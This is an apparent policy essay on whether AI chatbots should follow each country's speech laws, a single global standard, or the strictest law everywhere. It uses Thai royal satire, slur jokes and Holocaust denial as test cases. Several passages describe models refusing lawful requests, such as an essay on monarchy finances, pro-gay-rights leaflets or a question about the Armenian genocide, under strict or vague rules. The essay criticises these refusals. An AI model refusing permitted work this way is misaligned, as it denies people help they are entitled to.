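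Suppose a user in Thailand asks for a history of the 2020 protests in Bangkok, with examples of the protesters' satire. Under this policy, ChatGPT could write the history without jokes about the king and explain that it left them out because Thai law prohibits insulting the monarchy. The user would then know roughly what was missing, whereas an evasive answer would present the shortened history as complete.

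The example also shows a tension between two of the promises. If Thai law requires ChatGPT to leave out every serious criticism of the king, the answer is no longer balanced, even if each remaining sentence is true. The notice reduces the damage because readers know from it not to treat the answer as balanced, but the answer still lacks the criticism.

The February policy says without qualification that localisation won't override the binding rules in the company's rulebook. The rulebook itself, the 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), makes the same commitment but adds an exception for localisation "as it relates to legal compliance". The exception is hard to avoid, since a company can't follow local law while letting its own rules prevail in every conflict. But it makes the strength of the limits depend partly on what governments write into law. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged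 in the October 2026 version.

The rulebook's consumer promises also don't cover every user. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organisations that manage ChatGPT accounts for their members, to keep these promises, but doesn't require it. It argues that anyone can still use the consumer version. That is reasonable for an employee whose company has restricted its chatbot, provided the consumer version is available in their country.

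### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

The Estonian pilot is a version of ChatGPT for schools, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. By May 2026 it reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026), which described further localisation as the next phase. The government learning platform Apolitical reports that OpenAI built the students' application with researchers at the University of Tartu, and that it behaves very differently from the commercial ChatGPT. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the tools, which include a version of Google's Gemini, guide students through a problem instead of giving the answer, though some students try to get round this. In November the EU's education information network, Eurydice, announced that the programme was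 expanding across general and vocational schools.

The pilot shows that a provider can change a model's behaviour for one country's schools. It does not concern slurs or insults, and changing behaviour for schools is easier than getting a model to apply a country's criminal law. The pilot also shows why a democracy might want localisation. The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu identified 12 risks in an assessment for AI Leap, the foundation that runs the programme. One is "value drift", meaning that an application controlled by an outside company may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and limited bargaining power with American companies, so it has good reason to worry that "global" values will in practice be American ones.

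The plans for the United Arab Emirates are more controversial, and their most controversial details come from unnamed sources. On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with the technology group G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

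OpenAI officials confirmed to Albergotti that they were designing a fine-tuned version for the Emirati government's own use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which costs far less than building a new one. Unnamed people familiar with the project said the version would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion, and this account doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

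Albergotti also reported that ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to restrict it only for content that Emirati law prohibits, and to tell users when that happened. Albergotti gave a hypothetical example, not attributed to OpenAI, of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law.

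### How social networks withhold posts

Social networks have localised speech this way for more than a decade. In January 2012 Twitter, now X, announced that it could withhold a post or an account in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. Before that, it could only remove content for everyone. It first used the tool that October, after German police asked it to close the account of Besseres Hannover, a neo-Nazi group that the state of Lower Saxony had banned. Twitter hid the account only in Germany, where users saw a notice in its place.

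The process starts with a legal demand that identifies particular content. The company's staff compare the content with the law cited and can refuse the demand, ask for more information or withhold the content. Twitter's policy was to tell the affected user about the demand unless the law prohibited it. Twitter also sent copies of many demands to a public database, now called Lumen, where journalists and researchers could read them.

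Companies also publish counts of the demands they receive. Google began in 2010 and Facebook in 2013. Twitter reported about 43,000 legal demands for the first half of 2021, 95% of them from Japan, Russia, Turkey, India and South Korea. Such figures need careful interpretation, since the Japanese demands mostly concerned drugs, obscenity and moneylending. But they let outsiders see which governments use the system most and whether a company is becoming more compliant.

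### When there is no post to withhold

Some of this applies easily to chatbots that publish their replies. When the Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, it was ruling on specific words, and people outside Turkey could still read them. X could treat those posts much like posts by a person.

A private chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the chatbot writes it, so a government can't object to a particular verse about the king in advance. It will instead ask the provider to stop the model from writing a whole class of verses. The provider must turn a statute into a general instruction, and the model must apply it to requests that no lawyer has seen. Given a rule against insulting the king, a cautious model may refuse to help with a school essay on the monarchy's finances. Social networks also remove too much, but a demand about one post at least limits what the company has to hide.

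Checks on mistakes are also weaker for refusals than for withheld posts. When Twitter withheld a post in Germany, the author could object, and a reader in Austria could see the post and judge whether the German authorities had overreacted. When a model refuses to write a verse, there is no author to notify and no copy for people abroad to read. Researchers can send the same request from several countries and compare the answers, but a model's answer may vary between attempts, so they need many attempts before they can attribute a difference to the law.

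Notices that content has been withheld also work well for chatbots, where they matter more. A withheld post usually leaves a visible gap, but a model can write a smooth answer that shows no sign of what was left out. OpenAI's promise to flag omissions in each response is therefore at least as demanding as Twitter's notices were, provided the model flags them reliably.

A provider would have to report more than the number of demands it receives, because one demand could affect millions of conversations. It could publish the instructions it gives the model for each country, the law behind each instruction, and how often users see the resulting notice. The instructions would be the most useful of these, because lawyers could check whether they go further than the statute.

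A chatbot's refusal is in one respect less serious than a withheld post, because the user can still write the verse without the chatbot. Twitter hid words that someone had already written and wanted others to read. However, someone who depends on the model to write fluently in a second language loses more from a refusal than a professional satirist does.

### Full and conditional localisation

Under full localisation, a model refuses to write whatever is illegal in the user's country and writes whatever is lawful there, including the slur joke in the United States. Some versions also adapt to a country's customs or its government's political outlook.

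Conditional localisation keeps a common minimum of refusals in every country and adds more only where the law requires them. An official's displeasure isn't enough, and neither is a belief that most people in the country would find a joke distasteful. The table compares the two forms, using OpenAI's 2025 rules on hateful content as the common minimum and applying national laws as if the author were human.

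| Request | Full localisation | Conditional localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of a novel containing a slur | Written in all the countries compared | The same |
| Joke using the slur | Written in the United States and Japan, refused in France | Refused everywhere |
| Vulgar roast of a minister | Written in the United States, refused in Germany if it is mere abuse | The same |
| Satirical verse about the king of Thailand | Written in Canada, refused in Thailand | The same |
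| Text denying the Holocaust | Written in the United States and Japan, refused in Germany and France | Refused everywhere |

The two forms differ only on the joke and the denial text, which a provider may have its own reasons to refuse. American law permits people to write slur jokes but doesn't require a company to write them on request, so a provider that applies the common minimum rarely breaks any law. American users still lose some lawful speech, this time because of the provider's choice rather than a foreign legislature's.

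OpenAI's policy for ordinary ChatGPT users is close to conditional localisation, because it lets the model adapt its language and tone to local culture but leave content out only for legal reasons. The government version that Albergotti's unnamed sources described would be much closer to full localisation, because it would follow a monarchy's political line, which is not a legal requirement.

### Repressive governments

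The main objection to localisation is that the same system can enforce any government's restrictions. A provider that can refuse Holocaust denial only in Germany can also refuse satire of the king only in Thailand, and criticism of a ruling party wherever that party outlaws it. Once a provider has built this system, it can no longer tell a government that a local restriction is impossible.

The record of social networks supports this worry. In August 2020 Facebook blocked access within Thailand to Royalist Marketplace, a group of more than a million members who discussed the monarchy critically. Facebook complied with the government's demand even though it said the demand contravened international human rights law and planned to challenge it in court. Eight years earlier, Twitter had first used the same kind of country-level blocking on neo-Nazi content.

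Supporters of localisation reply that refusing to build the tool wouldn't make anyone in Thailand freer. The government could block the service, and users might be left with a domestic chatbot that censors more and discloses nothing. Albergotti notes that the UAE has spent years trying to develop models that reflect its own culture and values. Supporters also argue that the tool largely exists already, because any company building on a model can instruct it not to discuss certain topics. On this view, a provider can only choose whether to set public rules for how the tool is used.

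Those rules consist of disclosure and fixed limits. Disclosure tells users that the answer is incomplete, so they can look elsewhere, and it makes censorship more embarrassing for both the government and the company. But it depends on the company's willingness to keep doing it. Twitter stopped sending copies of demands to Lumen in April 2023, about six months after Elon Musk bought the company. Governments can also forbid disclosure. India, for example, requires official requests to block online content to stay confidential. OpenAI's February policy doesn't cover what ChatGPT would do if a law required an omission and also prohibited telling users about it.

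Disclosure can also leave people badly off even when it works perfectly. In Albergotti's hypothetical country, a user who asks about gay rights gets a full explanation for the refusal but no answer to the question.

The fixed limits are better at preventing propaganda than refusals to discuss a subject. OpenAI's commitment to objectivity would stop ChatGPT from telling consumers in the UAE that the monarchy has no critics. It is much less clear whether any of the limits would stop ChatGPT from refusing to discuss those critics if the law required it to. The ban on eroding participation in civic processes might, since people can hardly take part in politics without criticising those in power. But OpenAI decides what counts as erosion, and it has commercial reasons to define it narrowly. An investment company backed by G42 bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that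 the UAE could be important again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion.

Conditional localisation withstands the objection better than full localisation. A provider that acts only on binding law can ask a government to identify the statute, and it can publish the resulting instruction and refuse requests to promote a political line. A government can still get its way by passing a repressive enough law, so the provider also needs to decide which laws it will not follow.

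OpenAI's safeguards are weakest for versions that governments or other organisations control. Its promises of notices and objectivity bind it only in its consumer products, so a chatbot for Emirati officials could omit criticism of the monarchy without telling them. The officials could compare its answers with those of the global ChatGPT if they think to check and it remains available in the UAE.

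## The case for one standard everywhere

Under a single global standard, an Emirati official, a student in Toronto and a pensioner in Bern would all get the same answer to the same request. Much of the disagreement is about how strict that standard should be, but some arguments for having only one apply however strict it is.

### Arguments for a single standard

Adapting a model's refusals to each country's speech laws withholds satire about a king from the people he reigns over. A student can get a verse about the Thai king in Toronto but not after landing in Bangkok. Under a single standard, what a model will write doesn't depend on where someone connects to the internet.

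Supporters of localisation can reply that it also treats people equally, because it applies to each person the law their own legislature chose. This argument is much stronger for Germany than for Thailand, where people have little say over their laws.

A single standard also makes a model easier to predict and criticise. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Suppose a chatbot refuses to write the verse for a user in Canada. If the provider has one published rule that allows satire of rulers, the user can point out that the refusal is a mistake. With dozens of national rules, the refusal could also be the result of a Canadian rule, or of a Thai rule applied to the wrong person.

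Testing also takes less work. The five requests have five correct answers under a single standard, but up to 35 if the model is localised for seven countries, and testers need to know each country's law to work them out. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of its rulebook as possible with a few examples. *SpecEval* examines more generally whether anyone can efficiently measure how closely models follow their makers' published specifications. OpenAI's current models may not yet follow some of its published rules, because the company tries to describe the behaviour it expects up to about three months ahead.

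The political argument for a single standard is that a government cannot demand changes to its national version of a model if the provider does not make national versions. If Thailand asks for a ban on royal satire, the provider can answer that it has refused every such request. Once it makes an exception for Germany, Turkey can ask for one too. Critics can fairly object that the provider could add a national restriction in an afternoon by changing the system instructions. The protection therefore comes from the company's record of refusing, which a single exception weakens.

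Anthropic's *Usage Policy* holds customers to a similar principle by forbidding them to use its products to identify specific content to censor for a government. The rule doesn't restrict Anthropic's own choices, but a company with such a rule would find it awkward to draw up a list of forbidden satire for a ministry. The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with some government customers, so its "universal" standards have exceptions.

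Having no national versions also carries a risk that a government that can't get a local change will press for a global one. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. They agreed to check the reports first against their own rules, which applied worldwide. The legal scholar Danielle Citron called this kind of pressure "censorship creep", because European governments were influencing what people on other continents could post. Under enough pressure, a provider might similarly drop the verse everywhere if it won't make an exception for Thailand.

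### A standard close to US law

A permissive global standard would roughly follow American law. The model would refuse to write threats, targeted harassment and incitement to imminent violence, but write almost everything else, including the slur joke and the denial text.

Hardly anyone openly proposes this for chatbots worldwide. Reason magazine comes close when it calls Grok merely a tool. Elon Musk's position while buying Twitter in 2022 was closer to full localisation. He defined free speech as "that which matches the law" and suggested that people who wanted less of it could ask their governments for new laws.

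The best argument for using the American standard everywhere is that governments and companies can't be trusted to set a stricter one. Singapore jailed Subhas Nair for alleging that the authorities favoured Chinese offenders, and a company's hate speech filter could easily make the same mistake and block a complaint about racism.

However, most other democracies have rejected the American standard. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, consider the First Amendment the strongest protection for free expression, but reject it as a practical benchmark outside the United States because it protects speech that many other democracies prohibit. The First Amendment also restrains governments and sets no rules for what companies write.

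### A standard drawn from human rights law

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues prefer international human rights law, mainly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This 1966 treaty allows limits on speech only if they are clear and necessary for a recognised aim. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, address a similar argument to Anthropic. They point out that the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 never mentions human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think human rights law would give the document international legitimacy and a common language across countries and legal systems.

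It could also help a company resist governments. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who argues that companies with policies grounded in human rights are better placed to refuse when states ask them to remove legitimate speech. Thailand has joined the treaty, so a provider that refuses to ban royal satire could cite Thailand's own commitment. But Thailand still jails people for such satire, which shows that countries can join the treaty while agreeing on little.

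A harder problem is that the treaty binds states. A company that declines to write a joke leaves the user free to tell it, which a government ban does not. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that human rights law does not legally bind companies, and that it is unclear how far its standards should apply to chatbots, whose conversations are usually private. The treaty is therefore more useful for criticising a company's refusals than for working out what its model must write.

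### A company's own rules

Most providers write their own rules about harm and decency. OpenAI defends this by arguing that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value. If a model's only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have no written rules to debate, and the model would decide for itself what to refuse. On this view, a company has to make these choices anyway and should make them publicly.

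Companies make these choices partly for commercial reasons. One of the three goals in OpenAI's rulebook is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that such incentives lead companies to ban more speech than human rights law would justify. A newspaper story about a chatbot's racist joke can embarrass a provider, but many unnecessary refusals may attract no attention.

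### Current rules on slurs and hateful content

Some company documents, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution, describe how a model should behave. Others, called usage policies, tell customers what they may do. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose their account, even if the model did what they asked.

OpenAI's October 2025 ban on slurs and other hateful content also covers words written backwards, in code or in another language. The rules allow quotation only with enough context. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line, labels it as propaganda and explains the harm, while the rejected answer quotes the same line and adds only that it was once a common slogan.

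A translator has to supply the whole passage, because the model is not allowed to retrieve such material from a title or a link. The rules are less clear for a novelist who wants new dialogue for a racist character. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore makes an exception for artistic contexts, but the exception for hateful content mentions only critical, analytical and educational contexts. The model also avoids swearing by default, but it will swear if a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate.

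OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule on hateful content in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. Both updates focused largely on teenagers and included small edits that the notes don't describe. The reorganised rulebook followed in October 2026.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution lists seven things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but none concerns slurs or hate speech, and users can ask for crude language. Mor and colleagues note that firm rules generally provide more certainty, while broad standards adapt better to unforeseen cases but leave more room for biased decisions. Relying on judgement weakens the argument from predictability, because a model may treat two similar jokes differently even if its instructions are the same everywhere.

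Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. It prohibits inciting or promoting hateful behaviour and discrimination but does not mention slurs. It also prohibits humiliating individuals, which could cover a vulgar roast. It exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" only from its rule against impersonation. Its bans on misleading information about events and on conspiracy narratives that target a group would cover the denial text.

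Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the policies of eight companies in May and June 2025. Google's policy banned hate speech without defining it, and allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. The researchers considered this too vague to tell users what to expect. Only xAI had no rule on hate speech. It warned in its terms that people who used coarse language might get coarse language and crude humour back. Weeks later, after the posts that led to the Turkish court order, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech. Until then, its users had been subject to the company's judgement without a written rule they could read or dispute.

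These policies also require users to obey the law. Anthropic's prohibits violating any applicable laws "in your jurisdiction", and Google and xAI had similar requirements. A standard that is supposed to be global therefore depends partly on national law. A Thai user who asks Claude for the verse may be breaking Anthropic's policy, while a Canadian who makes the same request is not. Claude would be localising if it enforced the clause, but if it doesn't, the clause mainly makes the user legally responsible.

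### The five requests under each standard

The table covers written rules, but models don't always follow them. The roast is vulgar and mocks a minister's looks, and the verse contains no obscenity or factual claims.

| Standard | Translation with a slur | Slur joke | Roast of a minister | Verse about the Thai king | Holocaust-denial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to US law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
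| Human rights law | Allowed | **Uncertain.** Depends on whether it incites hostility or discrimination | Allowed | Allowed | **Uncertain.** Depends on whether it incites hatred of Jews |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Allowed if the user supplies the text | Refused | Allowed on request, subject to local law | Allowed, subject to local law | Refused |
| Anthropic usage policy, November 2026 | Allowed | Probably prohibited | **Uncertain.** May count as humiliation | Allowed, subject to the user's law | Prohibited |
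| Google policy, mid-2025 | Probably allowed as artistic | Probably prohibited | **Uncertain.** Google also bans insulting others | Allowed, subject to the user's law | Probably prohibited |
| xAI policies, mid-2025 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The choice between global standards matters most for the joke and the denial text. It makes almost no difference to the verse, because none of those standards would rule it out without a national law. For the verse, a provider has to decide whether to follow Thai law at all.

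### Whose values a global rule contains

Any global standard contains somebody's values, and the companies with the most widely used chatbots are mostly American. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy listed race, religion, gender and several other grounds for discrimination, followed by "any other identifying trait". It didn't name caste, although India's constitution has banned caste discrimination since 1950. The current version names it. OpenAI's 2025 list ended with "etc.", so a Dalit user couldn't tell from it whether caste counted. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to write a roommate advertisement that excludes white people but should write one that excludes parents.

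Defenders of company rules don't need to claim that these choices are neutral. OpenAI accepts that models often face moral questions on which people disagree, but argues that written rules at least let people see a choice, object to it and notice when it changes. The addition of caste shows that such lists can improve, and OpenAI made several changes to its rulebook in September 2025 after gathering public input. But OpenAI's own staff approve the final text, and a user in Kerala who objects to it can send them a comment but has no vote to remove them.

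A company's rule can also forbid lawful speech everywhere, as OpenAI's does with the slur joke. The usual reply is that users can write the joke themselves or try another chatbot. That works for one joke while chatbots differ, but it is less convincing when several large providers adopt similar bans, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues fear could set unstated limits on acceptable debate. Vague rules do more damage than narrow ones. DeepSeek prohibited "offensive" and "vulgar" content, which would rule out the roast and perhaps the translation.

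### Accepting a block or leaving a market

A permissive standard conflicts with more national laws than a cautious one. If ChatGPT wrote Holocaust denial on request in Germany, OpenAI would struggle to show that it was reducing the spread of illegal content, as EU law now requires. A company whose own rules forbid writing Holocaust denial avoids that conflict. But even fairly strict company rules allow the verse, so a provider that doesn't localise must be prepared for trouble with Thailand.

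A provider doesn't have to leave a country in advance, since the government may never object. If it does, the provider can ask for a formal order, challenge the order in court and publish it where the law allows. If the provider loses, it can still decline to change the model and let the government block the service.

Wikipedia is the best example of a single standard working. Turkey blocked it in April 2017 after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused to remove material linking the Turkish state to extremist groups in Syria. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the following month. Wikimedia had advantages that a chatbot company may lack. It is a charity with no Turkish sales to protect, and the court was willing to rule against the government. Even so, people in Turkey lost normal access to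 Wikipedia for almost three years.

Google's departure from mainland China turned out less well. Google had run a censored search engine there since 2006. In January 2010, after hackers attacked the company and tried to read the email of human rights activists, it announced that it would stop censoring results. In March it redirected mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, but Chinese filters still blocked sensitive searches. Google no longer censored results itself, but most Chinese users relied on Baidu, a domestic search engine that continued to censor.

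AI companies already stay out of some countries. Anthropic forbids customers from giving anyone access that violates its supported regions policy, and in 2025 it tightened its restrictions on China. It cited legal, regulatory and security risks, not the protection of satire, but its decision shows that a large provider can do without a large market.

For users, a government block is usually better than the company withdrawing. Some people can get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, although this may be illegal. If the company has withdrawn, using one to reach the service usually breaks the company's terms as well. A block also makes the government responsible for cutting off students and businesses to suppress a few verses, and it may decide that this is not worth the trouble.

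A threat to leave is more credible in a small market than in a large one. OpenAI could probably give up Thailand, but it would find it much harder to give up the 159 million monthly users it declared in the EU. A company that says it has one standard may therefore refuse demands from small countries but adjust its global rules to suit large ones. Having employees in a country also makes it harder to refuse that country's demands. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia. A provider that intends to accept being blocked rather than comply would be wise not to have employees in countries where it expects a block.

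## The case for applying the strictest law everywhere

No large AI provider openly defends a policy of refusing in every country whatever any one country forbids. In public debate, the policy comes up mostly as an accusation against social networks. The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by its Republican staff, alleges that the European Commission spent a decade pressing platforms to tighten rules that apply worldwide, and so limited what Americans can post. The committee has subpoenaed ten companies, including OpenAI, for their communications with foreign governments.

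Others reject the charge. *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, House Judiciary Committee Democrats' reply to a 2025 report, compares the Act to American laws on child abuse images and copyright. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argues in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Act applies only to services in the EU and doesn't require platforms to change what Americans see.

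Courts and regulators that want their own law to apply worldwide come closest to openly supporting the strictest law everywhere. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order making Google remove search results globally in a trade secrets case, reasoning that the claimant shouldn't have to sue in every country. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator tried to make X delete posts about a knife attack worldwide, although X had already hidden them in Australia. An Australian court refused. Both demands applied one country's law to particular items and did not require a company to obey every country's law at once.

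### Reasons a provider might choose it

The best reasons for the policy are practical. Like a single global standard, it gives the provider only one model to train and test, but it also reduces legal risk when the provider can't tell where someone is. A user in Bangkok may appear to be in Toronto, and a user in Toronto may send the verse about the king to Bangkok. A model that never writes the verse avoids both problems.

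The argument is strongest for models with published weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The provider then can't check where users are, add instructions for their country or withdraw the model if a court objects. It has to build any refusals into the model before release, and they will be the same everywhere.

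But the provider can't correct an excessive refusal in those copies either. If Thailand repealed its law on insulting the monarchy, models that people had already downloaded would still refuse requests because of it. Users with some technical skill can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, so the policy would be least effective against the people most determined to produce abuse.

A defender could add that the world loses little if models refuse too much offensive text. This is plausible for the slur joke, which most users will never want and the rest can write themselves, but much less plausible for other speech that some country forbids.

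### How one market's rules spread

A provider can end up applying strict rules everywhere without adopting that as a policy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because other countries copy them or because companies find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Schramm, 2025) lists Bradford's five conditions for this effect. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its standards strict. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, which the EU ensures by applying them to anyone who serves its residents. It must also be hard to offer one version of the product in Europe and another elsewhere.

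*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the idea to the draft EU AI Act. A company that has already decided to build a compliant version of its product may save money by selling that version everywhere, and the effect could extend to the general-purpose models that many products run on. Although the draft dealt mainly with product requirements rather than offensive speech, a provider that has trained a model to refuse Holocaust denial for Germany has a similar reason to use that model elsewhere.

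Cost also shapes speech rules on social networks. Keller explains that a single global set of rules is simpler, cheaper to run and less prone to error, and that a company may prefer to widen its own bans rather than pay lawyers to work out which posts break which country's law. Nunziato (2023), in *The Digital Services Act and the Brussels Effect on Platform Content Moderation*, expects the Act's penalties to push platforms' worldwide policies towards Europe's balance between protecting free speech and preventing harm.

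A rule that has to cover many laws is likely to be vaguer than any of them. The House Judiciary Committee's best evidence is an internal TikTok document from March 2024, which described changes to the company's global guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "marginalizing speech", including "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment". Those terms could cover a good deal of speech that is lawful in Germany and France, and even more that is lawful in the United States. A chatbot provider trying to comply with Thai, Pakistani and German law through a single instruction might tell its model to avoid disrespect towards revered people and institutions, and the model would then refuse a great deal that all three countries allow.

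Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, argues that the threat of legislation explains the most important changes better than cost does. Platforms took years to ban sexual images posted without consent, because campaigners could only embarrass them. They moved much faster on hate speech after the terrorist attacks of 2015 led European governments to threaten legislation. In December 2016, the European Commission's first review of the platforms' voluntary hate speech code found that they had removed only 28% of the posts reported to them. The day before the review came out, the companies announced a shared database for identifying terrorist images and videos. The timing fits Citron's explanation, though it can't show what the companies would have done without the threat.

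Citron defines censorship creep as the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. One cause is vague wording. The 2016 code was about illegal hate speech, but the commissioner responsible for it soon criticised platforms for leaving up "fake news" too. Another cause is secrecy, since a government that reports a post through a company's ordinary complaints system leaves no public record of the report.

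The third cause, worldwide enforcement, matters most for chatbots. Citron points out that if a French court convicts someone over a post, a platform would probably block it only in France. If the platform finds that the post breaks its terms of service, it removes it everywhere. A refusal that a provider trains into a model, like the terms of service, applies in every country.

Several writers doubt that European speech law spreads this easily. Schramm observes that a food safety rule can state how much of a chemical is allowed, whereas the Digital Services Act mostly sets broad goals, such as "due regard" for fundamental rights, and leaves companies to write the rules users face. Companies may therefore be spreading their own rules with an appearance of EU approval. In Verfassungsblog's *Will the DSA have the Brussels Effect?* (2024), Martin Husovec and Jennifer Urban expect most of the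 Act's duties to have modest effects abroad, because companies can confine many of them to Europe. For example, platforms seem to offer the option to turn off personalised recommendations only in Europe. Pershan, Madung and Shilongo (2024) also think many effects are unlikely to reach other regions.

Some people in poorer countries fear that companies, instead of applying a strict rule everywhere, will work hard against hatred in Europe and neglect smaller markets. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Global South Can Leverage EU Digital Services Act Principles* (2025) describes this fear of a "dark Brussels effect".

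The TikTok document is good evidence that one company changed its global rules because of European law, but it doesn't show that platforms in general adopt the strictest law they face. Keller cites Meta's January 2025 announcement of looser speech rules, which President Trump preferred. This suggests that companies respond to powerful governments whether those governments want more restriction or less. The think tank CSIS, in *Does the EU's Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, takes seriously the risk that Europe will set the benchmark for the whole world, but says that it "may not reflect current realities".

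Market size also limits the effect. In 2018 Citron quoted the legal scholar Jack Balkin's warning that if states could enforce their rules globally, the internet would end up "governed by the most censorious regime". Commercial pressure alone is unlikely to cause this, because a provider can afford to lose the Thai or Pakistani market. It pushes providers to follow the law of the strictest large market, and that law is far milder than the world's strictest law on each subject.

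### What a literal rule would remove

Taken literally, the policy would block much more than the verse about the Thai king. Tiwagorn Withiton is in prison for a T-shirt saying that he had lost faith in the monarchy, so the model would have to refuse a Canadian novelist who wanted a Thai character to say the same. Switzerland's offence of insulting a foreign head of state would rule out vulgar jokes about almost any president or monarch.

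Pakistani law would remove critical biographies of Muhammad and much of what former Muslims write about leaving the religion. The model couldn't repeat what Asia Bibi was accused of saying. Vague hate speech rules could remove more. Citron worries that a ban on inciting hatred against religious groups could cover criticism of the Catholic Church for hiding child abuse, or of Islamic fundamentalists for their treatment of women.

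Whether the model could quote banned speech would depend on which legal exceptions the provider kept. German law lets a history teacher quote the banned slogan "Everything for Germany". A provider that wanted complete legal safety would keep an exception only if every country with a similar ban had one. Without the exception for teaching, the model couldn't tell a student which words had led a court to fine Björn Höcke. Platforms have already penalized people by mistake for quoting offensive speech. In 2016, Facebook temporarily blocked Shaun King, a Black Lives Matter activist, for posting a racist message that someone had sent him.

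Applying the strictest law everywhere would also block some speech that has nothing to do with insults. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes "promoting" homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison. Under this policy, a provider that served Uganda would have to refuse to help a user in Toronto write a leaflet for gay rights. Following Singapore's treatment of Subhas Nair would also rule out some complaints about racism.

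The policy would also reward governments for passing such laws, because each new ban in any country would change the model for users everywhere. At present Thailand can punish its critics at home and block websites there, but it can't stop an exile in Paris from getting a chatbot's help with a pamphlet. Under a literal strictest-law default, a Thai law against the pamphlet would be enough to stop that help.

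### Whether laws can conflict outright

Laws sometimes conflict so sharply that any direct answer could be illegal somewhere. Suppose a history student asks a model whether the Ottoman Empire committed genocide against the Armenians in 1915. Answering yes could break the law in Turkey, where prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk in 2005 after he told a Swiss magazine that a million Armenians had been killed, although the case was later dropped. Answering no could break the law in Cyprus, where denying the Armenian genocide has been a crime since 2015.

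Refusing to answer satisfies both countries. Speech offences almost always punish people for saying something, so a provider can comply with any number of these laws at once by having its model say nothing. This is the policy's main legal advantage, but it means the model refuses to answer a basic question about history.

The Canadian Google case shows how hard it is to prove that two laws conflict when one merely permits speech. The Supreme Court of Canada said that courts might change the order to remove search results worldwide if obeying it would force Google to break another country's law. Google then persuaded an American court that it had no duty under US law to remove the results. A Canadian judge left the order in place because American law didn't forbid removing them. By the same reasoning, the American right to write a slur joke doesn't conflict with a French ban on it, since a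 provider can comply with both countries' laws by refusing to write the joke.

Following the strictest law everywhere would conflict with another law only if that law restricted refusals. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 against some kinds of content moderation by social networks, and Nunziato expected them to clash with European pressure to remove more content. But these laws cover users' posts rather than a chatbot's answers, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Moody v. NetChoice cast serious doubt on whether such laws are constitutional.

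In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans at the request of foreign powers might break US law, according to the FTC. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) explains that one worry was that companies would adopt a single global policy to simplify compliance with foreign laws. Ferguson's legal argument was that Americans don't expect a company to censor them "to appease a foreign power" and may be deceived when it does, The Record reported.

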